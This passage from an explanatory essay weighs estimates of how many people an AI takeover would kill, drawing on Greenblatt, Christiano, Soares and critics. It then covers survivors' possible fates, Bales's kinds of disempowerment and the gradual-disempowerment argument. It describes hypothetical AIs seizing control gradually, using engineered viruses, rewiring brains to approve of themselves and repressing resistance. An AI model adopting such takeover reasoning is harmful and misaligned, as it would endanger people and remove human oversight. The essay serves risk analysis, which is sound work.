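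On the third figure, one commenter thought killing nearly everyone would be the obvious move for an AI only slightly cleverer than humanity, because once it had enough robots, an engineered virus would make the rest of its plan much simpler. Greenblatt answered that an AI could gain control gradually, and that an early mass killing would provoke a stronger response. In *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, the AI kills people at the end, when doing so barely affects its chances of success. Greenblatt also asked whether killing 90 percent of people would help an AI much more than killing 30 percent, but nobody in the exchange had a good answer.

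### Higher estimates

An online critic of Greenblatt's notes expects about 89 percent of people to die after a takeover. The critic thinks an AI would probably kill either very few people or almost everyone. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, so the AI would either lose or exterminate them to end the threat. Armies, hospitals and power grids keep deaths down until they fail, and then deaths rise suddenly. The critic compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

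The point about resistance is a good one, because it is hard to imagine billions of people dying as a side effect of industry without the rest resisting. The comparison with airliners is weaker because passengers all hit the ground together, while people live in very different places and some could survive much longer than others.

The 89 percent also seems to depend on what the critic counts as a takeover. The critic gives a 29 percent chance of extinction or of a few survivors living as if in a zoo, an 8 percent chance that a superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer. If the 8 percent case kills half of humanity on average, the expected deaths across the first two cases come to 29 + 4 = 33 points. Dividing by their combined probability of 37 points gives 89 percent. This calculation leaves out every takeover that kills less than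 1 percent of people. If such takeovers made up 10 of the 63 points, the figure would be 33 ÷ 47, or 70 percent.

Christiano's figures are close to Greenblatt's. In a 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths closer to 50 percent than to 99 percent. In a separate list of guesses, he gave a 22 percent chance of a takeover and an 11 percent chance that most people would die because of one, which implies a 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill most people. He warned that he might give such a number as 33 percent one day and 66 percent another.

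Yudkowsky and Soares think it nearly certain that everyone would die. For the formula to give 99 percent with Greenblatt's other two figures unchanged, the chance of a motive would have to be below 2 percent. That fits their view that an AI would almost always end up caring about something other than people as they are. But part of the disagreement is about what counts as dying. Soares doesn't rule out a small future for humanity in an alien zoo, or on an asteroid that the AI has turned into a computer, but he thinks every plausible way of getting there involves something he would call death. Greenblatt uses a narrower definition, which doesn't count some scanned people as dead.

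### Whether the number matters

Greenblatt thinks disagreements of this size should change few decisions, since humans would lose control of the future either way. A safety measure that cuts the chance of a takeover by one percentage point would save, on average, 40 million lives if a takeover would kill half of humanity, and 71 million if it would kill 89 percent. Either figure would justify an enormous effort. Christiano likewise says the risk is unacceptable whether the chance of billions of deaths is 10, 50 or 90 percent.

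The number of deaths matters more for measures that would save lives without preventing a takeover. Greenblatt notes that such measures could reduce deaths from a takeover and from failed attempts at one. Better defences against engineered viruses are a plausible example, and they are worth more if an AI would let the survivors live.

The question also matters for what people say in public. A commenter on Soares's post pointed out that most people care far more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. Telling them that death is nearly certain would mislead them if the true chance were 50%. The commenter compared this to climate activists claiming that a missed emissions target would soon kill everyone. That seems right, and the same objection applies to anyone who reassures people that they would survive without describing how they would live.

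### What survivors might be left with

Estimates of how well survivors would live are even rougher. A commenter on Christiano's list guessed that many people would go on to live fairly reasonable lives in about half of the takeovers the commenter could picture. How survivors would live depends on the AIs' goals.

An AI that wants nearly everything for itself but devotes a tiny share of its resources to keeping humans alive might confine people to the kind of shelter Greenblatt describes. An AI that hoped to sell humans to aliens would also have reason to keep them somewhere small and secure. Making the shelter pleasant would take few extra resources, but the AI would have a reason to do so only if it or the buyer cared about people's happiness as well as their survival.

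An AI unwilling to spare even that much matter might scan people and run their minds as software. One commenter on the Redwood Research notes assumed 8,000 kilograms of habitat per person, and estimated that the same matter, as part of an extremely advanced computer, could do about as much computing in one second as all of today's computers would do in 3 billion years. The commenter concluded that biological humans would not last long after a takeover. But habitats of that size for 8 billion people would weigh only about a hundred-billionth as much as the Earth, so an AI that judges losses as a share of its total resources would hardly notice this one.

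An AI might also alter people if it wanted something specifically from them, such as their approval. Greenblatt gives the example of an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it highly. People are prominent in an AI's training, so it could develop such a desire, but Greenblatt expects that most AIs, after reflection, would care about something less specific than the state of the humans alive at the time.

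Greenblatt counts rewiring a person as death if it happens without informed consent and either turns them into an extremely different person or does something they would have thought as bad as dying. Asking the victims afterwards wouldn't settle whether this had happened, because the rewiring would have made them approve of it. On this definition, humanity could go extinct even if 8 billion human bodies were still alive and happy. An AI wouldn't undo the extinction by creating new humans later.

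Neglect is more likely from an AI that has limited goals, or from one that has a rule against killing but no wish to help. It would take what it needed and ignore the survivors, who might be free but hungry. About 1 billion people were alive in 1800, before electricity and synthetic fertiliser, and synthetic fertiliser now helps feed roughly half of humanity. If the takeover wrecked the fertiliser factories, or the AI used them for something else, billions of people could starve without anyone attacking them.

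People could live comfortably without influence only if the AI cared how they fared, or wanted so little that it could leave them most of what they have. Such an AI might still keep power because it expected people to misuse it. Sienicki and Sienicki call this permanent disempowerment only if people have lost both their influence over important decisions and every realistic means of regaining it. Relying on machines or handing over decisions for a while doesn't meet that test.

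### Three kinds of disempowerment

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2025), distinguishes three things that people could lose.

- **Domination** means that AIs have illegitimate power over people, which lets them make people do things they otherwise wouldn't. Power over someone can be legitimate. An honourable basketball coach decides how the players train, but with their consent and for their benefit.
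- **Incapacitation** means that people lose the ability to build good lives, for instance because they can't get food and shelter or form friendships.
- **Disenfranchisement** means that humans lose their influence over how civilisation develops.

The table applies these terms to the outcomes above.

| Outcome | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confinement in a habitat | Yes | At least partly | Yes |
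| Life as software | Yes, by whoever runs the computer | Depends on who runs it | Yes |
| Neglect | Little in practice | Yes, if supplies fail | Yes |
| Comfort without influence | Yes, on many views | No | Yes |

Bales thinks that takeover and the second and third kinds are all more likely when an AI's goals have no limit in amount or time. Such an AI might treat even slight human interference as a threat and repress people to prevent it. Bales adds that many systems with narrow goals could still do great damage together.

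Active domination is useful to an AI only if it is strong enough to control people but weak enough to need their work or fear their resistance. Bales calls this range of ability the Goldilocks zone and says it may not exist. A more capable AI might leave people to themselves, but it could still incapacitate them by taking the resources they live on, which doesn't require controlling anyone.

Bales mostly leaves open which kinds of disempowerment are bad. A cruel dictator's loss of control is different from a democracy's. In the hardest case Bales considers, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and a flourishing society, while AIs build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Humans have no say in most of what happens, but it is unclear whether they have lost anything they were owed. Bales suggests the answer depends partly on whether the AIs build something morally good. It also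 depends on whether we ask before or after the AIs exist. If AIs with moral status already outnumbered humans, it might be just for them to have more influence, but it wouldn't follow that humans should choose to create them.

Others do take sides. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) argues that losing autonomy is an existential risk in itself, because it would make humans more like slaves, however well their masters treated them. Luck is less worried about domination by a friendly AI. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), the philosopher Sven Nyholm also questions the common assumption that having control over AI is good and losing it is bad.

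Incapacitation is the easiest to judge, since being unable to build a good life is bad on almost any view. Disenfranchisement is harder to judge because hardly anyone alive today has a noticeable influence on civilisation, so an ordinary person might not feel the loss from day to day. The better reason to object is that people without influence can't correct anything that goes wrong, and their comfort would last only as long as the AI's goals favoured it.

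### Losing out without a takeover

People could end up in a similar position even if no AI seized power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without people. That dependence may matter more than anyone has noticed, because it has always existed.

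In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, and consumers do about 70 percent of the spending. People can buy coffee because they earn money by doing useful work. If AIs did the work, much of that money would go elsewhere, and companies would cater to whoever received it.

Governments also depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and administrators. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that this dependence encouraged states to provide schools and extend political rights. A state that got its taxes from AI companies would have less reason to do either. Culture depends on people too, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. It could do far more harm if AIs could keep it going.

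A loss in one area makes the others harder to defend. Companies that replace their workers can spend the extra profit lobbying against laws that would protect workers. None of this requires misalignment in the usual sense, because every AI could be doing exactly what its owner asked. The argument therefore doesn't need premise 1, and making individual AIs obedient wouldn't be enough to answer it.

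Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. If an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while the human share falls from all of it to a fifth, humans have 200, twice as much as before, but direct much less of what happens. This disempowerment is relative. It becomes absolute if AI companies also bid up the price of land and energy until food costs five times as much. The 200 would then buy only as much food as 40 did before, and many people might go hungry in a booming economy. Kulveit and colleagues think absolute disempowerment could end in extinction. They compare people in such an economy to cattle on an industrial farm, housed and fed by a system they neither understand nor influence.

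Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise for a while as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before the machines can do everything. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that people were safe.

Some readers object that the owners, politicians and consumers would still be human, so if AIs obeyed them, they could see that things were going badly and change course. Defenders reply that few shareholders know what their companies are doing even now, and that much of the damage would come from competition as a whole, not from a single decision that anyone could recognise as the mistake. An owner who kept human workers would lose business to one who didn't. But a government can restrict all owners at once, as it does with pollution limits. The argument therefore holds only if governments fail too, or fear falling behind countries that don't impose such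 limits.

They might not fail. Governments already support pensioners and many other people who do no paid work. Oil states offer a rough test, because their income depends much less on their citizens' labour. Norway has used its oil money to fund a generous welfare state. In Equatorial Guinea, a small elite has taken much of the wealth and most people have stayed poor. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive this kind of change if they are already in place. But both governments still need human soldiers and officials. A government that could replace them too would be easier to capture and much harder to remove.

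*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their place in society. If most people in a country couldn't afford food, there would probably be riots and political collapse, and either could stop data centres from being built. Kulveit and colleagues accept that past societies eventually collapsed when they failed to meet basic needs, but think this limit would disappear once the systems no longer needed people. It would therefore protect people only if the crisis came before machines could run the power stations without human help.

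There is little direct evidence either way. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for a small-scale form of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants, such as an assistant pressing someone into a value judgement that isn't authentically theirs. It doesn't count losing a skill as disempowerment, because someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where they want to go with GPS. For privacy reasons, the researchers could analyse only one conversation at a time, so their results can't show whether wages, taxes and votes are losing their influence over people in power.
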